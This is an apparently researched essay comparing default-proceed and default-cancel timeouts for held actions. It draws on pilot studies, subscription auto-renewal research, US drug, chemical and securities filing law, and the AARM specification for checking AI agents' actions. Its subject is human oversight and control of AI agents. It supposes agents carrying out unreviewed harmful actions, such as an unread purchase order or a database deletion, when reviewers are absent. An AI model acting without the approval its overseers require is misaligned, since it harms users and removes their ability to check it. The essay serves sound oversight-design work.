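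Somebody who runs a dozen coding agents could hit the same limit. If each agent stops for approval, adding more agents eventually lengthens the queue without getting more work done. Proceeding by default removes the bottleneck by letting actions run that nobody has had time to check. When mistakes would be serious, running fewer agents or giving them less dangerous tools may be better than either default.

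### When the operator has gone home

The main lesson from the 757 pilots is that people can approve an action without noticing what is wrong with it, and this should also apply to people reviewing an agent's actions. Reviewers may miss even more than the pilots did, because every descent in that experiment contained a conflict, whereas a reviewer may see 99 harmless requests for each harmful one. Reviewers are also likely to be busy with another task when a request arrives. Chen and colleagues note that people respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks, although a cue or some time to prepare may help.

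One disadvantage of requiring consent may be smaller for agents, because the pilots had an aircraft to land, while a user who must approve an email can usually take ten minutes over it. Requiring consent may therefore work better when nothing urgent depends on the answer, unless so many requests have piled up that the user hurries through them.

The comparisons between approval and veto carry over much less well, because they don't account for absent users. As an invented example, suppose people catch 60% of harmful actions when they must approve them and 70% when they can veto them. The veto would do better in an experiment with attentive operators. The table shows how many of 100 harmful actions would run in that experiment and in a queue where people review only one action in ten.

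| | Operator reviews everything | User reviews 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Default-cancel, 60% detection | 40 | 4 |
| Default-proceed, 70% detection | 30 | 93 |

Default-proceed lets through ten fewer harmful actions than default-cancel when the user reviews every action, but 89 more when the user is mostly absent, even though people are still better at spotting problems under it. Default-cancel also drops nine-tenths of the absent user's good actions, so the break-even rule still applies. But a designer who chose default-proceed for such a user because of its laboratory results would be wrongly assuming that someone reviews the actions.

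A system could recreate some of the laboratory conditions by holding the action indefinitely until the reviewer opens the request, and only then starting the waiting period. The purchasing email would still be in the queue when the manager arrived at 08:00. If she opened it and did nothing for two hours, it would go out. She would at least have had a chance to see the order for 4,000 parts, though she might open the email without reading it.

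## Automatic renewal against automatic cancellation in a newspaper trial

Newspaper subscribers can forget that they have a decision to make, unlike pilots and drone operators in an experiment. A trial subscription that becomes a paid one unless the reader cancels works like default-proceed, and a trial that ends unless the reader renews works like default-cancel. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) compared the two among 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper.

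Between May and August 2018, readers who had used up their ten free articles for the week, or who clicked on an article for subscribers only, saw one of eight offers at random. The trial lasted two weeks or four, cost nothing or €0.99, and either renewed or ended by itself. Under every offer, a reader who stayed on would pay €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. (A technical error spoiled one of the eight groups, and Miller and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.)

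To cancel, a reader had to phone the newspaper, use its contact page, or send an email or a letter, but renewing a trial that was about to end took one click in an email. The terms were easy to understand. When the researchers showed the offers to 101 online workers in the newspaper's market, 98 could tell whether the trial would renew.

### Readers who avoided the renewing trial

Of every 10,000 readers who saw a trial that cancelled automatically, about 34 took out some kind of subscription during the trial weeks, compared with 22 of every 10,000 who saw a trial that renewed automatically. These figures, which show a 35% drop, include people who bought something other than the trial, such as a €2 day pass. Take-up of the trial itself fell by about half. Charging €0.99 instead of nothing reduced subscriptions by only 9%.

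Readers who were sure they would cancel in time had little reason to care whether the trial renewed, so the drop suggests that many expected not to cancel in time. Using a statistical model, Miller and colleagues estimate that 46% of readers are inert, meaning that in any month they have an 85% chance of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. They estimate that about 92% of inert readers know this about themselves and the rest wrongly expect to cancel on time. With other ways of choosing the sample, the estimated share who know is at least 83%.

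These percentages are less certain than the drop in take-up. In the model, readers foresee their inertia either perfectly or not at all, though most people are probably somewhere in between. Readers might also have avoided the renewing trial because phoning to cancel is a nuisance, or because they distrust companies that renew automatically. The model includes both motives, and their estimated effects are small, but the experiment didn't vary how hard it was to cancel.

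### Readers who let it run

Of the 182 readers who took the two-week €0.99 trial with automatic renewal, 85 (47%) still had a subscription in the following two weeks, compared with 75 of 475 (16%) who took the same trial with automatic cancellation. The true gap was probably wider, because the counts seem to include readers who started late and were still in their trial. Miller and colleagues put the conversion rate under automatic renewal at about 13 times the rate under automatic cancellation, counting only people who went on to pay for at least a month.

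Only 49% of the 85 visited the newspaper's site in those two weeks, the same share as among readers whose trial had ended and who hadn't renewed. Among the 75 who still had a subscription under automatic cancellation, 91% visited, and they viewed an average of 63 pages each, compared with 24 for the 85. The groups were small and the period was short, and some of the absent readers may have come back later. But it seems very unlikely that most of them had considered the price and decided to stay.

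Readers who accept a renewing trial may already like the newspaper more, so comparing the two groups of trial takers doesn't isolate the effect of the default. Miller and colleagues therefore assumed that anyone who would take the renewing trial would also have taken the one that cancels automatically. Even if every reader who actively renewed after the cancelling trial would also have taken the renewing one, at least 23% of those who subscribed under the renewing offer were still subscribed a month after the trial only because of the default. These extra subscriptions fell as people cancelled, and had almost disappeared after eleven months.

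In the model, an inert reader who wants to leave when the trial ends has an 85% chance each month of staying subscribed. Her chance of still being subscribed after six months is therefore 38%, and if she is, she has paid about €180 by then.

### The long-run effect on subscriptions

In the first months after the trial, readers who had seen the renewing offer spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than those who had seen the cancelling offer. After about a year, they spent fewer. Over the whole period, 23% fewer of them ever took out a subscription. Much of this gap comes from the trial weeks, and the difference was 7% counting only the following 20 months. The newspaper still earned about 2.5 cents more for each reader who saw the renewing offer, but by month 16 the difference could have been due to chance.

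The long-run figure is less settled than the others. In their April 2023 draft, which used a larger sample, Miller and colleagues reported a 10% reduction in subscribers over two years.

A company that studied only its paying customers would miss the readers who stayed away and overestimate the share of readers who fail to foresee their own inertia. In the model, such people make up 4% of all readers but up to 20% of subscribers in the first months at full price. A developer who asks current users whether they like default-proceed could make a similar mistake, because users who dislike it may have turned it off or stopped using the agent.

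### When a new payment card reverses the default

The newspaper trial compared different people under different defaults. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) observed the same people under both defaults. A subscription normally renews if the customer does nothing. But when the customer's card expires or goes missing, the seller usually needs the new card's details, and the subscription ends if the customer doesn't provide them.

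Einav and colleagues used records from a large US payment network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. In an ordinary month, about 20 of every 1,000 people who had signed up cancelled. Around the time a card was replaced, about 80 cancelled in each of two months. The jump appeared whether the new card came 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up, so it wasn't just that people tire of a service after a certain time. People also kept buying groceries and petrol with the account as before, so they probably hadn't just moved their spending to another card.

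If customers reconsidered their subscriptions every month, those who had lost interest would already have left, and a new card would make little difference. The jump is therefore a sign that some customers had been paying for subscriptions they no longer wanted enough to renew. From its size and the rate of ordinary cancellations, Einav and colleagues estimated that customers had an 18% chance of making an active decision in an average month without a new card. The estimates ranged from about 4% to 50% across the ten services.

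The jump doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention, because a customer may know she no longer wants a service and still put off cancelling it. A new card also makes it more trouble to continue, so some people may lose a subscription they would otherwise have kept. Of the customers who stopped paying for at least two months, about a fifth came back, though not all of them had left because of a new card. Einav and colleagues believe inattention matters more than effort, but they call their evidence circumstantial.

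Einav and colleagues therefore calculated the effect on sellers' revenue twice. The average increase is 87% if inattention alone explains why customers fail to cancel, and 120% if the effort of cancelling alone explains it. They summarise this as roughly doubling revenue. The effect varies widely between services. Under the inattention model, fully attentive customers would keep one service for 3.9 months instead of 14.2, and another for 20.4 months instead of 23.8.

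Both estimates assume that automatic renewal doesn't change who subscribes in the first place. But the newspaper trial found that people avoid contracts that renew automatically, so a seller probably gains less from automatic renewal than these figures suggest. In either model, asking customers to decide every six months whether to renew would remove a little under half of the extra revenue. A user who has given an agent standing permission to run certain commands might also benefit if that permission expired unless renewed.

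### Silence as evidence of consent

Suppose half of a service's subscribers still want it. Those who do have no reason to act, and those who don't will do nothing in 82% of months, if the average from the card study applies. Out of 100 subscribers, 50 who want the service and 41 who don't would then do nothing this month. Knowing that a subscriber hasn't cancelled would raise the probability that she wants the service from 50% to only 55%. If those who didn't want it cancelled 90% of the time, the probability would rise to 91%.

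The same calculation applies to held actions. In the earlier worked example, nobody objected to 94 of the 100 harmful actions or to any of the good ones. An action that nobody has stopped by the deadline therefore has a 0.94% chance of being harmful. The chance was 1% before the hold, so an unread queue provides almost no information about what its owner wants.

Agreeing in May that a subscription may renew isn't the same as deciding in October to pay for another month. The subscriber did accept the rule when she signed up, and many readers in the newspaper trial seem to have accepted the risk knowingly. Likewise, a user who turns on a timer for her purchasing agent accepts that some emails will go out unread, but she hasn't approved an order for 4,000 parts. She can also accept the rule only if she knows about it, and Claude Code's users weren't told when Anthropic added a timer.

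An action that ran because nobody answered is weaker evidence of what the user wants than a click on "allow", so developers should be particularly careful about letting an agent learn from silence. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that even repeated clicks may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task, and shouldn't by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

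Silence is poor evidence of refusal too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the software that surrounds a model, objects to default-cancel on these grounds, describing a timeout that denies a request as one that "answers for the person". Its rule is that the software should never answer automatically, even if the work stalls. However, a designer can choose default-cancel because of the break-even rule without believing that silence means no.

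### Where subscriptions differ from agents

A subscription charge is small and recurs, so a customer who misses one month can still stop the next. An agent's action, such as deleting a database, may happen only once, leaving no later chance to stop it. People probably pay more attention when more is at stake, provided they know the request exists, so silence about a large payment would then be more informative than silence about a newspaper subscription.

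A newspaper subscriber has weeks to act and Devin's user has only thirty seconds, but the user may be sitting at the screen, so either could be more likely to respond. A longer wait doesn't guarantee more attention. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) presents a theory in which attention fades as a trial gets longer, so sellers can choose its length to make customers forget. The fading is an assumption of the theory, not a measurement, but it's a reason to test long waiting periods before relying on them.

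Sellers also profit from inertia and can make cancelling needlessly hard. An agent's "refuse" button should take less effort than a cancellation letter to a newspaper, so more people may use it. But a reviewer has to find out what is wrong with an action, which is harder than knowing whether she wants a newspaper.

People who oversee agents may not have the foresight that the newspaper's readers showed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI systems, found that participants sometimes chose to check less and sometimes failed to notice that they were checking less. A person could know that she forgets to cancel subscriptions and still expect to read every request from her agent.

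### A trial with held actions

In an equivalent trial, researchers would randomly assign users of an agent to have unreviewed actions either proceed or be cancelled by default, and would tell them which rule applied before they started. The researchers should assign users rather than individual actions, because people may change how often they check the queue once they know the rule. A third group could have an open-ended hold with one reminder, and the researchers could vary the waiting period within each group.

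The researchers would need to record how many users agree to use the agent and what work they give it, and keep everyone in the analysis, including those who decline. Otherwise the results would miss people who avoid a default they don't trust. For each held action, the system would log whether the user opened it before the deadline and what happened next. The researchers could plant harmful requests, as in Anthropic's test, and secretly block them from running. They should also count the good actions that lapsed and record how much work it took to repeat them.

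A few days later, each user could look at a sample of the actions she never responded to and decide whether she would have approved them. This would directly measure how often users who don't respond would have consented. Yan's experiment included parts of this design, since participants answered questions about their preferences beforehand and reviewed the executed actions at the end.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose users stop 6% of harmful actions under one default and 12% under the other. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 350 harmful actions in each group, even if the actions are all independent. If only 1% of held actions are harmful, each group would need about 35,000 held actions. Planting more harmful requests would reduce the number of held actions needed, but might make users more alert than usual.

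Nobody appears to have published such a trial of held agent actions by November 2026. Yan compared ways of giving permission but not what happens when time runs out. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions, and only the information on the screen varied. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) varied how often 48 people confirmed an agent's steps, and found that confirming along the way made tasks 13.5% faster than confirming at the end. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but a random number generator supplied the approvals.

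The trial seems feasible in a real product. *Wink* (2026) reports a live randomised test of a system that corrects a coding agent's mistakes. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the system was on. A company that can count such interventions could also count how many held actions its users open before the deadline.

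## US drug, chemical and securities filings: laws that give silence a meaning

Congress has been choosing between the two defaults since the 1930s. Companies file with a federal agency and wait before selling a new drug, making a new chemical or offering shares to the public. The law determines what happens if the agency does nothing by the deadline.

| Filing | Time for review | If the agency does nothing |
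|---|---|---|
| Sale of a new drug, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days | The company may sell it |
| Sale of a new drug since 1962 | 180 days | The company may not sell it |
| Clinical trial of a new drug | 30 days | The trial may start |
| New chemical before 2016 | 90 days | The company may make it |
| New chemical since 2016 | 90 days | The company may not make it |
| Offer of securities | 20 days | The company may sell them, unless it has asked to wait |

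The stricter rules for drugs and chemicals are open-ended holds, not default-cancel, although each has a deadline that the agency can miss.

### Sixty days to stop a new drug

Before 1938, a US company could sell a drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937, people began dying after drinking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug that worked well against bacterial infections. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a chemical similar to antifreeze. Bren (2001), in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) magazine, reports that 107 people died, many of them children. The government could fine the company only for calling the product an elixir, because an elixir has to contain alcohol and this one had none.

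The US *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required companies to file an application for a new drug with safety studies, a list of ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect on the 60th day unless the government acted first. It could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day if it needed more time, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. This default-proceed rule tightened the law, which previously had no waiting period.

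The Act also barred companies from claiming on a label or in an advertisement that an application had taken effect. This was sensible, because a customer could easily have mistaken 60 days of silence for a government endorsement.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA as a reviewer in August 1960. In an interview for the FDA, she recalled that an application went through automatically if the reviewers had no objection or forgot the deadline. They got a reminder on the 59th day to check that a letter had gone out about any application that worried them. Even so, there was always a fear that somebody would be "asleep at the switch", and she understood that this had happened once.

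The agency had few doctors to review applications. Kelsey remembered twelve or thirteen, several of them half-time, while Bren counts seven full-time and four part-time.

### How Kelsey kept restarting the clock

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already available in much of the world. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application because she was new and they expected an easy case.

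Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found problems with the drug application. Kelsey thought many of the reports the company had submitted from about thirty doctors were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The pharmacologist was unsure how well the body absorbed the drug. A drug can look harmless in animals because very little of it reaches their blood.

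Kelsey could hold up the thalidomide application without proving that the drug was dangerous. If a reviewer told the company that its application was incomplete, the application counted as withdrawn, and the company had to resubmit it with more data. Each resubmission started a new 60-day clock. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes her first letter as neither a rejection nor an approval. The three reviewers had to list their objections in detail, and Kelsey considered it unfair to set an application aside and then send an "incomplete" letter just to beat the deadline.

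In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more information. A drug that could damage an adult's nerves in a few months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months, so she and her colleagues asked what was known about its use in pregnancy. Merrell had studied only its use late in pregnancy. It offered to add a warning to the label but would not run a new study.

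Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, repeatedly phoned and visited Kelsey and complained to her superiors. The company wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, when it expected to sell the most sedatives, but it missed that season in both 1960 and 1961. On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

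Without the restarts, the FDA could have postponed the application only until the 180th day, in early March 1961, almost nine months before the news from Germany. After that, it would have had to refuse the application formally or let it take effect. By repeatedly finding the application incomplete, Kelsey turned a rule that let applications take effect by default into something close to an open-ended hold.

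She had to send a letter before every deadline, though. As a hypothetical example, suppose Merrell had resubmitted immediately after each letter, creating nine 60-day review periods in the 18 months before it withdrew its application. If the FDA had a 1% chance of missing each deadline, it would have had about a 9% chance of missing at least one. Under a rule that required FDA approval before sale, a missed deadline would have delayed the drug instead of allowing it to be sold.

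### Thalidomide reached Americans anyway

FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits Kelsey with saving perhaps thousands of people from death or lifelong disability. Bren reports an estimate that more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities, and puts the number born in the United States at 17. Kelsey recalled that in about half of the American cases, the family had obtained the drug overseas.

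The other cases came from what Merrell called investigational use. The company had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. Its salespeople had told doctors the drug was about to be approved, and some doctors heard they needn't bother much with records. The FDA knew about only thirty or forty investigators until April 1962, when it requested a complete list.

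The 60-day rule played no part in this harm, because those 2.5 million tablets had effectively no waiting period. The 1938 Act let the government exempt drugs intended only for research by qualified experts, and companies didn't yet have to show the FDA their evidence before testing a drug on people.

American reviewers examined the thalidomide application and stopped it, so the default never took effect and the case doesn't prove that default-proceed fails. The births in Europe also don't show what happens when an American reviewer misses a deadline. The American outcome depended heavily on one reviewer's judgement. If Kelsey had agreed with her supervisors that sleeping pills were easy to review, she could have approved thalidomide under either law.

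Kelsey's recollection of one missed deadline is weak evidence about the old default. A better test would be a list of the drugs whose applications took effect without a proper review, with the good and harm each drug did.

### What Congress changed in 1962

A bill to tighten drug regulation had been stuck in Congress for years until the news about thalidomide revived it, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) replaced an application that "shall become effective" with one that the government has to approve. Within 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, the government must either approve the application or offer the company a hearing on whether it can be approved. If officials miss this deadline, the drug no longer goes on sale by default.

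Later improvements in drug safety can't be credited to the new default alone, because the 1962 amendments made other changes too. They required evidence that a drug works, made companies keep records after approval, and gave the government a faster way to take a dangerous drug off the market. Under the 1938 Act, the government had to give notice and offer a hearing before suspending an application that had taken effect. Kelsey called withdrawal "quite a tedious procedure" and thought it best to settle every problem beforehand. Since 1962, the head of the department has been able to suspend approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to public health, and hold the hearing afterwards.

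There is a good case for the default even without a disaster. When a drug goes on general sale, the people at risk are patients, who mostly can't judge its safety themselves. Many people may have taken it before anyone notices a pattern of injuries. Some injuries, such as the missing arms of children harmed by thalidomide, are permanent even if doctors stop prescribing the drug.

Waiting can cost lives too. If the new drug treats a fatal disease and nothing else does, patients may die while the application sits on somebody's desk. C in the break-even rule is then very large, and the rule alone doesn't favour holding the drug back. For a sleeping pill, C was mostly two lost Christmas seasons and some bad nights, since other sedatives were available. (Merrell did have a more serious argument, which was that thalidomide was much harder to use for suicide than barbiturates. Kelsey saw some truth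 in this but didn't think it outweighed the unknown risks.)

The FDA still has a 60-day deadline, but it now applies to deciding whether an application to sell a drug is complete enough for a full review, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Kelsey's reviewers declared applications incomplete to stop them from taking effect automatically, but today even a complete application only moves on to review.

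### Clinical trials still start by default

Before a drug reaches that stage, the company has to test it on people. It first files an *investigational new drug application*, or IND, with the results of laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a *clinical hold* or lets the trial begin sooner. Until the IND takes effect, nobody may give the drug to a human subject (FindLaw, *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*).

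In the United States, a company needs FDA approval to sell a drug whose effects it has studied for years, but it can give a nearly unknown drug to people in a first trial if the FDA doesn't object within a month. The difference makes sense because a first trial usually involves a few dozen people, whom researchers watch for side effects, while a drug on general sale may reach millions of people whom nobody is watching.

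Merrell's distribution of thalidomide had been a trial in name only, and the 1962 amendments addressed several of its faults. They allowed the FDA to require animal tests before human ones and to require each investigator to sign a promise to supervise the patients and not pass the drug to anyone else. Investigators also had to tell people that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless this wasn't feasible or a doctor judged it contrary to the patient's interests. Rules issued in 1963 required companies to report alarming side effects immediately.

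Even if the FDA stays silent, a trial still needs approval from an *institutional review board*, a committee that checks whether the trial treats its subjects ethically. Each subject must also consent. For an agent, the equivalent would be an action that runs unless the security team objects, but only after the person it affects has approved it.

### Why a clinical hold has to be quick

FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987) explains how the agency designed the hold. Companies had asked for 48 hours' notice before any safety hold, and some wanted other holds delayed until they had used up their appeals. The FDA refused. Its reviewers had little time to decide, since a trial could begin after 30 days and the company could then change it substantially without advance notice. The agency promised to try to discuss problems first, but it could impose a hold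 informally and send the written explanation up to 30 days later.

Whenever an action proceeds by default, the reviewer needs a way to stop it within the time remaining. A clinical hold takes one message from a reviewer, much like Devin's "Wait for my approval" button. The agency can also lift a hold by telephone, or limit a hold to a single unqualified investigator while the others continue.

The FDA also narrowed the reviewers' job, which makes thirty days a more reasonable period. In the first phase of testing, reviewers concentrate on the subjects' safety. In later phases, they can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to answer its question. The FDA accepted that some badly designed early trials might go ahead as a result, but thought this unlikely to happen often and not a serious safety concern.

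The FDA can terminate a trial immediately if it finds an immediate and substantial danger to people's health. This limits the number of people harmed, but even a first dose can cause permanent injury, so an early trial isn't reversible. The law relies on early trials exposing only a small number of people.

It also relies on companies and doctors reporting what they see, including injuries, to the people who can stop a trial, and they haven't always done so. Kelsey later ran the branch that reviewed INDs. Its staff compared some investigators' records with the results submitted to the FDA and found serious discrepancies, including falsified data. After thalidomide, companies again distributed an experimental drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, to large numbers of doctors without adequate control.

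### How much time the 30-day default saves

If silence meant "no", healthy volunteers would be slightly safer whenever the FDA fell behind, but promising drugs would have to wait until it responded. The process is already slow. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports figures from Martin Makary, then head of the FDA, showing that the average time from a company's first request for advice on an IND to permission to start was about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China.

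A default can save only the time that an application spends waiting for an answer. The 30-day wait accounts for less than a tenth of the 380 days, so even abolishing it would leave most of the gap. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, told BioSpace that most of the delay in early trials arises at the hospitals and clinics that run them, not at the agency (*Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*).

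The government's current attempt to speed up the process does not change the default. In September 2026 the FDA announced a pilot, open to applications until 30 October, in which companies prepare their INDs with research institutions and submit them in parts (FDA, 2026). Reviewers can comment on each part as it arrives, which gives them more time before the deadline starts to run and may uncover problems early enough to avoid a hold. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) notes that the 30-day clock would start only when the last part was in, and that the FDA alone would still make the decision.

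A larger change may follow. Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026) mentions a proposal in the FDA's 2027 budget request to create a faster alternative for certain first-phase trials, depending on their risk.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to review a new industrial chemical before a company could manufacture it. The EPA could extend the period to 180 days for good cause. If the EPA took no action by the deadline, the company could start production.

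This rule let production proceed by default, with weaker safeguards than a clinical trial has. A company had to submit its existing safety data but didn't have to run a standard set of tests first. Nobody enrolled the workers who handled the chemical or the people who lived near the factory, asked for their consent or monitored their health. Halting production later was possible but difficult. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, a proven cause of cancer, because the agency hadn't justified the ban as the Toxic Substances Control Act required.

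In June 2016 Congress amended the Act. The EPA now has to decide whether a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, may present one, or is unlikely to, or whether the agency lacks enough information to judge. A company can't begin production until the EPA has made that determination. If the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, the EPA has to impose restrictions, such as protective equipment for workers or a limit on releases into water.

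Congress kept the 90-day deadline but changed the consequence of missing it. The agency must now refund the company's fee and still finish the review. This alternative to proceeding by default makes delay cost the reviewer money without releasing an unreviewed chemical. The refund doesn't cover a lost year of sales, however, so the company still bears most of the cost.

Reviews became slower. The number of pending cases grew sharply in the months after the amendment, as the EPA applied the new requirements to notices it already had. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA did not complete most of its 2017–2022 reviews within 90 days, and partly blamed poor workforce planning.

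Chemical manufacturers say the delays show that the new system doesn't work. They argue that companies will introduce new products abroad first, and that customers will meanwhile keep using older and sometimes more harmful chemicals. Environmental groups answer that the old system was fast because it let chemicals through with little information, and that the EPA needs more staff and better submissions from companies.

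Both arguments can be right, because they concern different quantities. The manufacturers are describing C, the harm from holding back a good chemical, which falls partly on the public when the new product would have replaced a worse one. The environmental groups are describing L. Some chemicals persist in soil and water for decades, and no later order can recover them. A longer review time shows only that C has gone up. Judging the reform also requires knowing how many harmful chemicals the EPA has restricted that would previously have entered production unchanged.

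The best candidates for a quicker route are chemicals that break down fast, stay inside closed equipment and replace something known to be worse. A regulator's missed deadline is a poor reason to start making a persistent chemical that ends up in drinking water.

### Securities and the clause that stops the clock

A company that offers shares to the public files a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. The Securities Act of 1933 makes the statement effective 20 days after filing, so the sale can go ahead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can step in if the statement is incomplete or misleading, but the Act doesn't require it to approve the statement.

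Most companies going public opt out of this default by adding a short clause, called a *delaying amendment*, which keeps the statement from taking effect until the SEC declares it effective. One reason is that SEC staff usually send comments, and a company would rather correct a mistake before selling shares than after. Another is that a share price set 20 days in advance could be badly wrong by the day of the sale. With the clause, the company can set the price at the last moment and ask the SEC to declare the statement effective that day.

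The arrangement depends on SEC staff being available to declare registration statements effective. When the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, the SEC sent home about nine-tenths of its staff, including most of the people who do this. Every company with a delaying amendment was then on hold indefinitely, with no reviewer.

The SEC advised companies that they could remove the clause and let the 20 days run. On 9 October it made this more practical by indicating that its staff wouldn't recommend action against companies that did so and left the final price out of the statement. It also reminded companies that they remained liable for what they filed.

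Several companies used the route, including the drug developer MapLight Therapeutics and Navan, which sells software for booking business travel. Navan raised about $923 million at the end of October, and its shares closed 20% below the offer price on their first day. Shares also fall after offerings that the SEC has reviewed, and a review covers what a company discloses, not whether its price is fair, so the drop isn't evidence that the missing review did any damage.

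The shutdown ended on 12 November. SEC staff resumed their reviews, and companies still waiting could restore the clause and return to the usual procedure. The handful of offerings that went ahead in those six weeks is too few to tell whether unreviewed statements contain more errors, particularly since companies confident in their paperwork had the most reason to proceed. Some of the companies that proceeded had received SEC comments on earlier drafts before the shutdown, so their statements were not entirely unreviewed.

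### What liability can replace

A misleading registration statement harms the investors who buy the shares. The harm is mostly financial, so a court can repair at least some of it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the statement misstated or left out something important, and they don't have to show that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they show they investigated the statement with reasonable care.

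This gives private reviewers a reason to do much of the SEC's work. A bank that may have to pay for a false statement will have its own lawyers check the company's contracts and will ask the auditors for written assurances, whether or not the SEC reviews the filing. The review rate stays high during a government shutdown because these people have money at stake and are still working. The harm from waiting also favours the default here, since a company that misses a good month for selling shares may raise much less or run short of cash.

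Liability is only a partial substitute for review. Lawsuits take years, settlements often return a fraction of what investors lost, and a bankrupt company may have nothing to pay. Investors who bought into a bad business have no claim if its filing was accurate. The threat of a lawsuit deters only those who can pay and expect to be caught. The purchasing agent has no money to lose over an order for 4,000 parts, so the company that runs it or the one that built it needs the incentive to check its work.

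Compensation also can't replace review where it can't repair the harm. Thalidomide's manufacturers faced lawsuits in several countries, and the compensation helped families pay for care, but it didn't prevent the injuries because nobody had known in time that the drug was harmful.

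## The AARM specification and the choice of default by stakes

US law specifies what happens when an agency does not respond on matters involving drugs, chemicals and shares. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a security specification with no legal force. It describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every action before it runs. It sets requirements but reports no experiments.

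For each action, the software chooses one of five outcomes. It can allow the action, deny it, change it, ask a person to approve it, or *defer* it, which means suspending it because there isn't enough information to decide. Suppose a rule requires approval for orders above $1,000. If the purchasing agent's email orders parts worth $3,000, the software asks the manager to approve it. If the software has no price for the order, it can't apply the rule, so it defers the email.

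### What AARM does with silence

AARM requires a time limit on both approval requests and deferred actions, so it does not allow an open-ended hold for either. An action awaiting approval must block until a decision arrives, and AARM recommends default-cancel if none arrives in time ("DENY on timeout recommended"). For deferred actions, it requires default-cancel: "DENY on timeout MUST be the default behavior" and "fail-open on timeout MUST NOT be permitted". To *fail open* is to let an action through when the check on it fails or gets no answer.

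The stricter rule covers deferred actions, the ones the software is unsure about. This seems reasonable because nobody has managed to assess those actions, whereas an approval request at least matches a clear rule.

AARM's wording on approval requests is unclear about what happens when nobody answers. An action "MUST block" until somebody decides, but denial is only "recommended" if nobody does. Under the first rule, an unanswered action could never run, so the recommendation would be unnecessary. A company that sells default-proceed could cite "recommended", and a strict auditor could cite "MUST block".

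AARM also requires the software to defer any action that depends on the result of a deferred one, while unrelated actions should continue. Once the number of deferred actions in a session passes a limit that the operator sets, the software must deny "subsequent actions". Read literally, that would include a harmless document search, though Errico presumably means actions that the software would otherwise have deferred.

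### Who uses it

Errico wrote AARM as an independent researcher. On 30 April 2026, he announced in a post for the security company Vanta that the company was giving the specification to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He remains chair, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM*.

Claw Times, a news aggregator, reported in spring 2026 that the AARM count was 40 "conformant and aligned" companies. That figure does not separate companies that meet the requirements from those that only support them. One of the 40, Runlayer, announced that it met all nine requirements. Airia (2026) announced in August that it conformed. Vendors submit evidence and a working group reviews it, according to the AARM project's repository.

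Runlayer and Airia both sell software for controlling agents, so their announcements are evidence of vendor interest. They don't show how many customers have turned the controls on, how long their waiting periods are, or whether anyone answers the requests.

### Other guidance on unanswered requests

Most of the other guidance also recommends or uses cancellation by default. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of Amazon's advice to its cloud customers, recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back to a safe action, "typically blocking the operation". It also warns against letting an agent stall indefinitely because its reviewer is away. In the software library documented in SafeAI's *Approval Workflows*, requests expire as denied after an hour unless the developer chooses otherwise. In Zhang's PunkGo, the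 operator can set a timeout, which counts as a rejection.

In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, the default is to deny an action if nobody responds within five minutes. Developers can choose to allow the action instead, but Microsoft expects this to be rare because an unimportant action wouldn't have needed a person's approval in the first place. This argument is good if the developer has chosen well which actions need approval, but it is much weaker for a coding agent whose user approves 97% of requests.

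The same tutorial has a less cautious default for actions that no rule covers. Its sample policy has no rule about writing files, so the agent may write them without asking, whereas an action held for review stops if the reviewer doesn't answer. The default for uncovered actions probably matters more to a developer who copies the sample, because it determines which actions a person gets to see.

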